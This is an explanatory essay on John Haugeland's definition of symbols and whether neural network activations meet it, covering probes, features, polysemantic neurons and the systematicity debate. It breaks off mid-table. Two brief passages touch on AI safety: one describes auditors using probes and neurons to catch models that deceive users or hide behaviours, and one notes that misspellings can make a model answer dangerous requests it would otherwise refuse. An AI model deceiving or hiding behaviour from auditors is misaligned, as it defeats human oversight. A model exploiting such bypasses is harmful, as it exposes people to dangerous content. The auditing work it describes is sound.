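# Haugeland's Symbols and Neural Networks: Do Internal Representations Have Fixed Meanings, and May Interpretability Require Them To?

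## How neural networks hold information, and what is being asked

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through many multiplications and additions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what the numbers in a network stand for and how they lead to the output. Older computer programs seem easier to read. The philosopher John Haugeland described the ordinary computer as a machine that manipulates discrete tokens by rules, under a systematic interpretation of what the tokens mean. None of this is apparent in a neural network. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether a network nevertheless works this way, and about whether anyone needs it to.

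### Units, layers and activations

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic design of neural networks has not changed since the first ones. Simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted links. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its link, adds up the products, and usually applies a small further step, such as replacing negative results with zero.

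Suppose that two units feed a layer of three, and that their activations are 1 and 3. The first unit in the layer has weights 2 and −1, so its sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0. The second has weights 0.5 and 1 and produces 3.5. The third has weights 1 and 0 and produces 1. The layer's output is therefore [0, 3.5, 1]. Such a list is a vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. The next layer takes this vector as its input, and so on through the last layer.

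A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It adjusts them a little at a time until the network gives suitable outputs. Modern networks can have trillions of weights. A researcher who has the network on a computer can record every activation, switch off any unit and run the network again, but an activation of 3.5 comes with no label to show what it represents.

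### Text tokens at both ends

A language model handles discrete items at its input and output. It takes in text tokens, which Griffiths and colleagues describe as words, parts of words or symbols, and its basic training is to predict the next one. The possible text tokens form a fixed list. An input either contains entry 500 or it does not, and no text token lies halfway between entries 500 and 501.

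The first step inside the model swaps each text token for a vector. Layer after layer then transforms these vectors. At the end the model compares the last vector with a vector for every text token on the list, turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks one. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers goes round this loop many times, and each time it crosses the same stretch of continuous numbers. So the dispute concerns what lies between input and output. (A text token is also not yet a token in Haugeland's sense, a symbol token, which is one physical occurrence of a symbol, such as a particular chess piece.)

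### One unit per item, or many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, set out two ways in which units could hold information. The simpler gives every item a unit of its own, and they call this a local representation. In a distributed representation each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Here are three items in both codes, with four units that can only be on (1) or off (0):

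| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| onion | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, the second unit is on only when the item is a gorilla. In the distributed code, the third unit is on for both chimpanzees and onions, so it doesn't identify the item by itself. Hinton and colleagues treat each unit as standing for a set of items, and the item as whatever the sets have in common. The first unit stands for chimpanzee-or-gorilla and the third for chimpanzee-or-onion, and only the chimpanzee belongs to both.

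One advantage of a distributed code is that it has more room. The local code above has space for one more item, while four on/off units have sixteen possible patterns, which leaves thirteen free. Another advantage is that similar patterns have similar effects. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding 0.3 to the link from each active chimpanzee unit to an output unit for "likes onions". The output for chimpanzees rises by 0.9. The output for gorillas, which share two of those units, rises by 0.6, although nobody taught the network anything about gorillas. In the local code, the gorilla output would not have changed. The output for onions also rises by 0.3, which is not useful. Hinton and colleagues call harmful spillover of this kind interference.

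They also show that vague units can together make a precise code. Suppose something has *k* continuous measurements, such as the position, size and tilt of an edge in a picture, and each of *n* units switches on whenever those measurements fall inside a round zone of radius *r*. The pattern of active units changes each time the measurements cross the border of a zone, and they cross more borders when the zones are bigger. The number of positions that the code can distinguish along a line grows as *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). With six measurements, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as fine, even though each unit has become less specific. This works only while few things are present at once, because the patterns interfere with one another when things are crowded together.

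Whether a code counts as distributed depends on what one compares it with. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto liken "distributed" to "moving" because, although each unit must represent something, a code is distributed only relative to some other list, such as a list of familiar concepts. The first unit in the table is part of a distributed code if that list contains "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", but it is a local code if the list contains "ape".

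### Directions, features and probes

Real activations can take values other than 0 and 1, which gives patterns a geometry. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an example with two units. The vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and the network encodes a sentence by adding the vectors of its concepts, so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

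Neither unit stands for dogs here. The first is active for dogs and, more weakly, for jumping. But three times the first activation minus the second is 6.3 for "dogs", 0 for "jump" and 6.3 for "dogs jump", so this combination shows whether dogs are mentioned, which neither unit shows alone. It is a small example of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. To build one for dogs, a researcher collects activations for many sentences, labels each sentence by whether it mentions dogs, and uses a training procedure to find the multipliers that best separate the two groups.

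A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property of the input may vary. Adding more of [2.0, −0.3] to the vector strengthens its "dogs" component. In early language networks, the step from "king" to "queen" was nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one male-to-female vector would serve for both pairs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that such arithmetic worked better on some tests than on others. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, got 75 per cent of analogies right on some tests and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

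The property that varies along the direction is a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use the word for a thing inside the network, such as a unit or a direction, and sometimes for a thing in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. It is safer to use "feature" only for the content and to name the vehicle explicitly.

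What a probe finds depends on which feature the researcher thought to look for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that tried to read whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When probes instead read from the same activations whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent.

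The linear representation hypothesis generalizes these observations to the claim that networks represent features as directions. In the version given by *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a vector *h* inside the network encodes concepts *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, each concept has its own vector *c*ᵢ, and *h* is their sum, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ. In the strong form of the hypothesis, all features work like this, and in the weak form, some do. The strong form has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single line can capture. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always answer that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Even where a direction exists, it can drift from one layer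 or language to another, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Early studies of image networks found single units that seemed to stand for red, or for a vertical edge. But researchers later found units that responded to unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. The most famous was a unit in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

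The "dogs jump" example gives one explanation. Nothing in training requires a direction to line up with a single unit, and when it doesn't, the unit responds to parts of several features. The usual account adds that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it packs them into overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For several years this account persuaded much of the field to stop studying single units and look for better parts with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list.

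In the autumn of 2026 several researchers reopened the question. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that units mostly grow by adding offshoots of what they already detect, rather than by packing unrelated things together at random. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended with "do it yourself". The first and last seem unrelated only to someone who missed the middle step. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a unit's activation) have one main job, but admits that this figure depends on what counts as a single job.

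Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, distinguish what activates a unit from what the unit then contributes to the model's output. One unit they studied helps to produce the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. They found a unit contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

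These results concern the units in one part of each layer, which researchers usually call "neurons". In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of these units' activations in one model and raise its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, but they too found some genuinely polysemantic units. Even a small share of the units can be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each text token and the largest about 286,000.

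### Three questions in one

To ask whether networks contain symbols with fixed meanings, and whether interpretability may require them to, is to ask three things at once.

The first question is whether a network contains discrete units, parts with definite boundaries like the pieces in a chess set. A unit need not be a single neuron; it might be a group of neurons or a direction. The fact that a code is distributed does not settle the question. Hinton and colleagues, who did more than most to promote distributed codes, thought it wrong to see them as an alternative to the structured schemes of older AI, and more fruitful to see them as one way of implementing those schemes.

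The second question is whether those units, if there are any, have fixed meanings. This is a separate question because either property can occur without the other. The written word "bank" is discrete, but it can mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies continuously but always means temperature. Philosophers would say that the first question is about vehicles and the second is about how vehicles are tied to contents.

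The last question is whether interpretability may require either. "Require" can mean several things here. A research tool may work only on the assumption that such units exist. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis use it this way, to justify a method. Someone may also hold that an account of a network explains nothing until it names units with stable meanings. A stronger demand would be that engineers build networks to have such units.

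The answers matter to anyone who examines a model's internals, for instance to see whether it deceives its users or hides behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in models that have had extra training. They also report that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

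An auditor who relies on readings like these has to know what they measure. If a direction meant "deception" in the sentences used to build the probe but means something else in the conversation under review, a low score should not reassure the auditor. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature is present in the activations and whether it affects the output. Only an intervention, such as changing the activations and observing the output, can provide evidence about whether the feature has an effect.

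Another, cruder danger is that probes and sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion using standard statistics. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative accounts of the computation and to state how uncertain the finding is.

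## What Haugeland meant by a symbol

Deciding whether a neuron or a direction is a symbol requires a definition of a symbol, and Haugeland gave an unusually exact one. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, builds up the notion in stages, from board games to computers, and his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* covers the same ground. He was explaining rather than defending the idea behind the AI research of his day, in which programmers wrote symbols and rules by hand. In 1981 he thought it an open question whether everyday intelligence works by manipulating symbols. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, he said that the symbol-manipulation approach had been misguided.

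### Games with tokens

Haugeland compares a formal system to a game in which players manipulate tokens according to rules. To define one, you specify the tokens, the starting position and the moves allowed in any position. His simplest example is peg solitaire. The board has 33 holes in a cross, and every hole except the centre one starts with a peg. The only legal move is to jump a peg over an adjacent one into an empty hole and remove the peg it jumped. The player wins by finishing with a single peg in the centre.

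Nothing else matters to the game. The colour, weight and market value of the pegs don't affect which moves are legal, and neither does the weather. People also call politics and courtship games, but almost anything might turn out to be relevant in those.

One could therefore play solitaire with marbles or, on a big enough board, helicopters. A less obvious substitute uses two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. At the start, domino D4 is in the finish basket and the other 32 are in the start basket, and the player tries to reverse this. Three dominoes form a triad if they have the same letter and consecutive numerals, or the same numeral and consecutive letters. If one of the two outer members of a triad is in the finish basket and the other two members are in the start basket, the player may move each of the three to the other basket.

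This game has the same structure as peg solitaire. Arranged in rows by letter and columns by numeral, the dominoes form the cross, with D4 in the centre. A domino in the start basket corresponds to a hole with a peg in it. Switching D2, D3 and D4 on the opening move corresponds to jumping the peg in D2 over the peg in D3 into the empty hole at D4. Haugeland calls two games formally equivalent when every position in one has a unique counterpart in the other, the starting positions correspond, and every move between two positions in one game has a matching move between their counterparts in the other.

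The pegs are all of one type, whereas the domino game has 33 types. Haugeland concludes in a note that the number of types is not a "deep" property of a formal system. The domino game draws finer distinctions among tokens and coarser ones among positions, and the two balance out. Similarly, two different counts of the symbols in a network may describe the same system.

### Types, and tokens built from tokens

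The rules of a game determine its types. Two tokens belong to the same type if the rules treat them the same way in the same circumstances. In some fancy chess sets every pawn is a different figurine, but they are all pawns because they have the same moves. Similarly, the type of an activation pattern in a neural network depends on what the later layers do with it. Two patterns that look different on a researcher's plot are tokens of one type if the rest of the network handles them identically.

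Unlike peg solitaire, algebra has indefinitely many types of token, because each different formula is its own type. A few rules are enough to cover them all because every formula is also a position in a lower-level game, whose tokens are letters and signs, and the rules of algebra apply to a formula through its structure. For instance, when both sides of an equation contain the same addend, one may cancel it, whatever it is. This rule turns *x* + 5 = *y* + 5 into *x* = *y* and 3*a* + *b* = 7 + *b* into 3*a* = 7, and it also covers formulas that nobody has written yet.

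Haugeland thought this feature essential to symbols. In *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy, writing as JMC (1987), quotes a passage from the 1985 book. In it, Haugeland grants that a symbolic system of thought might be nothing like English, but says it would still need "compositionality and arbitrary basic meanings". Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. The basic meanings are arbitrary in that nothing about the shape of "7" makes it stand for seven.

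### Poker chips and coloured sand

All formal systems are digital in Haugeland's sense of the word, which is wider than the usual one. In 1981 he gave three conditions for being digital: the system is self-contained, so the outside world makes no difference to it; every relevant feature is perfectly definite, with no borderline cases; and a player can check whether a move is legal by looking at a finite number of things.

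The 1985 definition, reproduced in Indiana University's *Some quotes from John Haugeland's 'Artificial Intelligence'*, instead describes a digital system as one with positive and reliable techniques for producing tokens ("writing") and identifying them again ("reading"). A positive technique "can succeed absolutely, totally and without qualification". Writing includes any manipulation that changes the position, such as moving a bishop in chess. Reading implies only the ability to tell tokens apart by type and position, not understanding.

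The Open University's *4.1.1 Formal systems*, a course text that follows Haugeland, explains "positive" with a chess knight that stands near the edge of its square, a4. The knight is still completely on a4, not 80 per cent on it. "Reliable" is a weaker requirement, which the technique meets if it succeeds nearly always, since nobody can guarantee perfection.

Haugeland uses two ways of betting at poker to show what digital systems gain from this. Some players bet with plastic chips and others with tablespoons of coloured sand. In both cases, blue counts for a hundred, red for ten and white for one. Sand allows fractional bets, which chips do not, but nobody can measure it exactly. Suppose the error is 2 per cent and a player bets 613 units with six blue spoonfuls, one red and three white. The error on the blue sand is 2 per cent of 600, or 12 units, which is four times the value of all the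 white sand, so the player might as well leave the white sand out. A player with chips can count six blue ones exactly, so the three white chips still matter.

The larger a system is, the more this counts, because a small error in one component can cause a bigger error in the next.

Whether an activation works like a chip or like sand depends on whether later layers ignore small differences in it or respond to them. Activations look more like sand, since a unit that produces 3.5 could also have produced 3.49, but something that varies continuously can still have distinct settings. The selector switch on a stereo passes through every angle between AM and FM, yet the angles in between do nothing, and a good switch always ends up definitely at one setting or another. On the stereo's tuning dial, each angle tunes a different frequency, and getting a station exactly right takes judgement.

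Haigh, in *Defining Digitalities I*, goes further and argues that being digital is a feature of how a person or a machine reads an object, not of the object itself. If so, a researcher can read a network digitally by rounding every activation to "on" or "off", even if the next layer responds to the unrounded values and so does not read them digitally. The lecturer who compiled the quotations for Indiana University has a similar complaint about linguists, who treat speech sounds as discrete tokens that speakers store and read almost without error. The lecturer sees no evidence for this beyond the linguists' intuitions.

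### Machines that play by themselves

An automatic formal system is a physical device that manipulates the tokens of a formal system according to that system's rules, like a chess set that plays chess with nobody touching it. Haugeland's model is a slightly generalized version of the machine that the mathematician Alan Turing invented on paper. It has storage bins, which hold one token each, and a finite number of execution units, each with its own rule. An indicator picks out one execution unit, one bin to read from and one bin to write to. At each step, the active unit checks the token in the first bin, puts the token its rule specifies into the second, and resets the indicator, all without regard to what the tokens mean.

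In most positions of an interesting game several moves are legal, so the machine also needs a way to choose. An average chess position offers 30 or 35 legal moves, and looking ahead five moves for each side involves about 10¹⁵ possibilities. If the machine considers only three options at each turn, the number falls to 59,049. To pick those three, programmers rely on rules of thumb, such as never trading a queen for a pawn, but these sometimes rule out a brilliant sacrifice.

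Haugeland observes that a machine can infallibly follow fallible rules. A language model's mistakes are therefore not evidence that it lacks symbols, because a machine that manipulated symbols perfectly would also make mistakes if it followed crude rules of thumb.

### Fifteen marks, a trillion readings

The tokens described so far have no meaning. An interpretation is a regular, systematic specification of what all the tokens of a system mean, and the Open University's *4.1.4 Interpreted automatic formal systems* reserves the word "symbol" for tokens that have an interpretation. A symbol in this sense stands for something outside the system. A chess knight has permitted moves but stands for nothing, so chess is a formal system but not an interpreted one. Working out how the pieces move means learning the formal system, which is different from finding out what the pieces stand for. This distinction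 answers McCarthy's objection that Capablanca, the future world champion, succeeded in interpreting chess at the age of three.

Where does an interpretation come from, if the tokens do not carry it with them? Haugeland imagines that somebody finds a machine which prints strings such as =5=1÷ and 71÷92×. The strings contain fifteen marks: the ten digits, the four signs of arithmetic and the equals sign. Read in the ordinary way they are gibberish. They might be in code, however, with each mark standing for what some other mark usually means. There are 15 × 14 × 13 × … × 1 such codes, or about 1.3 trillion. Here are two of them:

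| Mark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | + | − | × | ÷ | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 4 | = | + | − | × | ÷ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Code B | 6 | = | ÷ | × | − | + | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under these codes, six of the machine's outputs read as follows:

| Output | Under code A | Under code B |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
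| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| =61=040 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

The machine's outputs read as equations under both codes, but they are all false under code A and all true under code B. Code B also helps us predict how an unfinished output will continue. Suppose the machine has printed 7401 so far. Under code A this reads "1 × 4 =", which doesn't help us guess the next mark, because the equations are false in no particular pattern. Under code B it reads "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be ×, which stands for three.

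A single output would not have been enough to pick out code B, because =5=1÷ could also mean 2 + 2 = 4, 3 × 3 = 9, or 7 − 7 = 0. The other outputs eliminate rivals like these. If the first output means 2 + 2 = 4, then the third, =÷3−1−8, has to consist of 24, an operation, a digit, the equals sign, and a two-digit answer that starts with that same digit. The operation can't be addition, because the mark 5 already means that. The only equation that fits is 24 − 2 = 22, which would need three different marks to mean 2.

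Nothing in the marks singles out one code, so somebody has to assign one. The choice is not arbitrary, because Haugeland takes interpreting something to mean making sense of it, and nearly all of the trillion codes turn the outputs into nonsense. A code that does so is hardly an interpretation at all. One false equation among many true ones would still be meaningful, but if the equations were constantly and randomly false, the marks would have no meaning. Haugeland calls an interpretation that makes a system's outputs true a "rare and special discovery", but he does not say it has to be the only one.

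An interpretation must also include a rule for combining the meanings of an expression's parts. The Open University has a version of the puzzle with fourteen letters and over 87 billion possible codes. In the correct code, one of the machine's answers is 3, for 3 + 6 / 3. That is right only if the operations are done from left to right, as on a basic pocket calculator. Doing the division first, as schools teach, gives 5.

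### When the semantics takes care of itself

Logicians and mathematicians can guarantee that a system's outputs will be true by choosing axioms that are true under the interpretation and rules that never lead from true tokens to a false one. Then, in Haugeland's best-known sentence, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Syntax is the formal side of the system, its tokens and moves, and semantics is the meanings. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "semantic engine" for an automatic formal system with an interpretation for which this holds. A pocket calculator is one example, and the basic idea of cognitive science, as he describes it, is that intelligent beings are semantic engines too.

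McCarthy asks whether the fact that 7 + 8 = 15 makes a calculator print 15, and doubts that the question is worth pursuing. On Haugeland's account, it has a reasonable answer. The shapes of the tokens and the rules for moving them alone cause the calculator's output, and the designer arranged them so that the results agree with arithmetic.

Outside mathematics, truth is not enough to go by. Questions, commands and jokes are neither true nor false, and a true statement can still be senseless as a reply. Haugeland therefore adds further tests of whether an interpretation makes sense of a system:

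- Rationality. The system should draw obvious consequences from the tokens it has and tend to remove those that conflict.
- Reliable contact with the world. If a certain token appears whenever a rabbit runs past, it probably doesn't mean "Lo, a flaming giraffe". Likewise, a token that means a decision to do something should normally lead to that action.
- Cooperation in conversation. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a system that answers "Chicago" makes more sense than one that answers with an irrelevant truth about arithmetic.
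- The preconditions of speech acts. A system that keeps offering to sell the planet Mars, or proposing marriage to its own spouse, makes little sense.

Haugeland did not think this amounted to a theory. He called his list "motley", knew of no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and considered the problem one of the deepest facing cognitive science.

The rabbit test is the one interpretability researchers apply most often. They find that a direction is active when the input mentions dogs, and conclude that it stands for dogs. This is a start by Haugeland's standards, but it doesn't show whether the network then uses the token as one about dogs, for instance by inferring what would follow from there being a dog, or whether the reading fits with the readings of everything else in the network.

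### Original and derived meaning

We can use code B to make sense of the machine, but the machine works without it. Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss the distinction Haugeland introduced for such cases, between derivative and original meaning. Meaning is derivative if it comes from something else that already has meaning, as the meaning of smoke signals and writing comes from people. Otherwise it is original.

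In 1981 Haugeland was not persuaded by critics of AI who argue that a computer's tokens can only have derivative meaning, however intelligently the computer behaves. A book doesn't act on the opinions in it, which is one reason people attribute them to the author. A robot that acted on its opinions, defended them and changed them in response to counter-evidence would give people grounds to think the opinions were its own. He thought critics would do better to argue that symbol manipulators would never behave that intelligently.

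By 2006 he had added a further condition, arguing that nothing can be about the world unless it can be wrong about the world. Scientists meet this condition because they care when theory and observation conflict, and because some of them are prepared to give up the whole theory in a crisis. The kind of original meaning he thought distinctively human depends on this sort of responsibility, and he was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of it.

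Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, calls derivative meaning parasitic and compares a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to, such as horses. He proposes tying the elementary symbols to non-symbolic representations that pick out such things from sensory input, and he thought neural networks might be good at learning these representations.

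Derivative meaning is enough for something in a network to count as a symbol. The numerals in a calculator are symbols in Haugeland's sense, even though all their meaning comes from people.

### Two neighbouring definitions

Newell and Simon use "interpret" in a different sense from Haugeland. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, treats computers as physical symbol systems and holds that such systems have what general intelligence requires. As Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes* explains, a system in their sense interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. A computer that receives the instruction "add" and then adds has interpreted it, without needing an observer with a codebook. So "the network interprets this vector" can be true in Newell and Simon's sense even if nobody has an interpretation of the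 vector in Haugeland's.

Harnad gives a definition with eight parts. A symbol system has arbitrary physical tokens and explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens. It manipulates tokens purely by their shape, combines them by rule, and has both atomic and composite tokens. The entire system also has a systematic interpretation. Most of this agrees with Haugeland, but the requirement that rules be explicit is stricter. One can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule is not written down anywhere inside it, so for Harnad the thermostat does not follow a symbolic rule. The execution units in Haugeland's version of the Turing machine also have rules, but his definition does not require those rules to be tokens.

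### Five conditions

One can draw five conditions for symbols from Haugeland's texts. The list is a reconstruction and not his own.

| Condition | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Definite type | A positive and reliable technique can tell which type a token belongs to. | Settings of a tuning dial |
| Interchangeability | The rules treat tokens of one type alike, so that one can replace another. | Banknotes at a collectors' auction, where a rare serial number raises the price |
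| Composition | Tokens combine into larger tokens, and the parts and their arrangement determine how the rules treat the whole and what it means. | Warning lights on a dashboard |
| Systematic interpretation | One specification covers all the tokens, and the system makes sense under it. | The fifteen marks under code A |
| Constancy | A type has the same meaning wherever its tokens occur. | The written word "pen" |

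The last case comes from the sentence "The box was in the pen", which Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss as a problem for machine translation. A translator has to work out from context that the pen is a playpen and not something to write with.

A system can meet some of the conditions and fail others. Peg solitaire has definite types and interchangeable tokens but no interpretation. Printed English has definite letters and words and is compositional, but many of its words lack a constant meaning. A neural network may also meet only some of the conditions. That would not rule out its having representations, since Haugeland later wrote about kinds of representation that are not symbolic.

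Fixed semantics usually means constancy, which has the least support in Haugeland's text. He never argues for it, but he builds it into the arithmetic puzzle, where each code gives a mark one meaning for all six outputs. Without some constancy, a systematic interpretation would be too easy to find. If "=" could mean 1 in one string and 9 in the next, a patient reader could find a true equation in almost any string, and making all six outputs true would be no achievement.

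The conditions leave out Harnad's requirement of explicit rules because a trained network would fail it before anyone had examined its activations. The network's weights do not spell out rules in tokens that the network then looks up.

### Variables, levels and the digital chip

Constancy also can't be absolute, because Haugeland leaves part of the interpretation open. Most mathematical systems are only partly interpreted. The letters of algebra are variables, and the user decides which numbers they stand for. The rule that turns *x* + *x* into 2*x* preserves truth whether *x* is 3 or the speed of a satellite. So constancy only requires a type to stand for the same thing throughout a calculation. If *x* starts as 3, it may not become 10 halfway through, though it can be 10 in the next calculation.

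Something similar may happen in networks. The Othello network in Lee and colleagues' survey represents which pieces belong to the player about to move, so the same activations go with black pieces on one turn and white pieces on the next. Their meaning changes with every move if a researcher labels them "black", but stays the same if the label is "mine". Researchers should therefore look for a better description before concluding that a unit has no constant meaning.

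Haugeland also thinks that one computer is many machines at once, each at its own level of description, and he denies that any one of them is what the computer really is. With a suitable program, an ordinary computer can imitate any other automatic formal system, within the limits of its memory. The imitated system is a virtual machine. A LISP programmer, for example, writes for a virtual machine that the hardware imitates, often through several layers. Haugeland thinks it foolish to say that computers only shuffle ones and zeros, because the machine that people care about may be several levels higher and have nothing to do with numbers.

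Distinguishing these levels helps answer an objection. Neural networks run on digital hardware, whose bits are as definite as poker chips and have a systematic interpretation as numbers. According to the objection, every neural network therefore manipulates symbols, and there is nothing left to investigate.

The premises are correct, and the conclusion is correct at the level of the chip. The chip manipulates numerals, and the numeral for 3.5 means 3.5 wherever it occurs. But those symbols stand for numbers, and the dispute is about whether anything in the network stands for dogs or deception. An architect can use a computer to calculate how shadows will fall on a building, with definite tokens for each ray of light, and nobody concludes that the shadows are symbols. *Physical symbol system* reports a related point by David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that if every 0 and 1 counts as a symbol,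 Newell and Simon's hypothesis is only that intelligence can run on a digital machine, which is a much weaker claim than the one people argue about.

The reverse argument, that a network cannot contain symbols because its activations are continuous, fails for the same reason. The voltages in a chip are also continuous, yet engineers build definite bits out of them. A network could in principle build symbols out of patterns of activations in a similar way.

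Haugeland's definitions are strict enough to answer a critic who says that, with so many levels to choose from, somebody will always find one that contains symbols. For one automatic system to imitate another, each position of the imitated system needs a counterpart in the imitating one, and the imitating system has to make the corresponding choice every time. So a researcher who proposes a level of symbols above the activations has to say which activations correspond to which symbols, and the rules for those symbols then have to predict what the network does next. A real network might pass this test only approximately, or only for some inputs. Haugeland admits that his definition of equivalence is a little stricter than it needs to be, but he gives no way to grade a network that only partly passes.

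## Whether vectors can carry the structure of symbols

Critics have long doubted that neural networks can meet two of the five conditions for symbols, composition and interchangeability. The sentences "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" illustrate both. They contain the same words, and each word makes the same contribution wherever it appears, so only the arrangement differs. Words on a page can be arranged from left to right, but a vector is only a list of numbers, and it is not obvious how it could represent their arrangement.

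### The systematicity argument

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anybody who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts. Both thoughts consist of the same parts, so a mind that can build one already has everything it needs to build the other.
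3. The representations in a network have no parts in this sense. A unit that stands for "dogs chase cats" does not contain a unit that stands for "dogs". Its label helps the reader but has no effect on the network, and an engineer could easily include a unit for this thought and none for the reverse.
4. A network therefore leaves systematicity unexplained. An engineer could give it representations with parts, but then it would only be a way of implementing a system of symbols.

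Without step 2, a thinker would be like a traveller who has memorized a phrase book and knows some sentences but not closely related ones.

*Systematicity redux* presents the conclusion as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a "language of thought", it offers no alternative to one. The second outcome is a problem only for people who want networks to replace symbols. If the question is whether a network contains symbols, implementing them counts as containing them.

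Some critics attacked the first step, arguing that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Others attacked the third. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had been putting structured representations into networks since the early 1980s, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Today's language models make it harder to argue from behaviour alone. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They can also be erratic, since a misspelling or a change of capitalization can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. Griffiths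 and colleagues conclude that the behaviour people used to cite as evidence for symbols in the human mind is no longer good evidence for them, because neural networks now show it too. By the same reasoning, fluent recombination doesn't show that a model's vectors have parts, so researchers have to examine the vectors.

### Multiplying a word by its place

Adding word vectors, as in the "dogs jump" example, loses the order of the words. If cat is (1, 2) and dog is (3, 1), then "cat dog" and "dog cat" both add up to (4, 3). Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of recording what goes where.

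Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in the late 1980s, the tensor product representation (TPR). It gives a vector to each word, the filler, and another to each position, the role. Let the first position be (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and writes the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Cat in first position gives [[1, 0], [2, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row, and dog in second position gives [[0, 3], [0, 1]]. Adding the two grids gives the representation of the whole:

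| Sequence | Plain addition | TPR |
|---|---|---|
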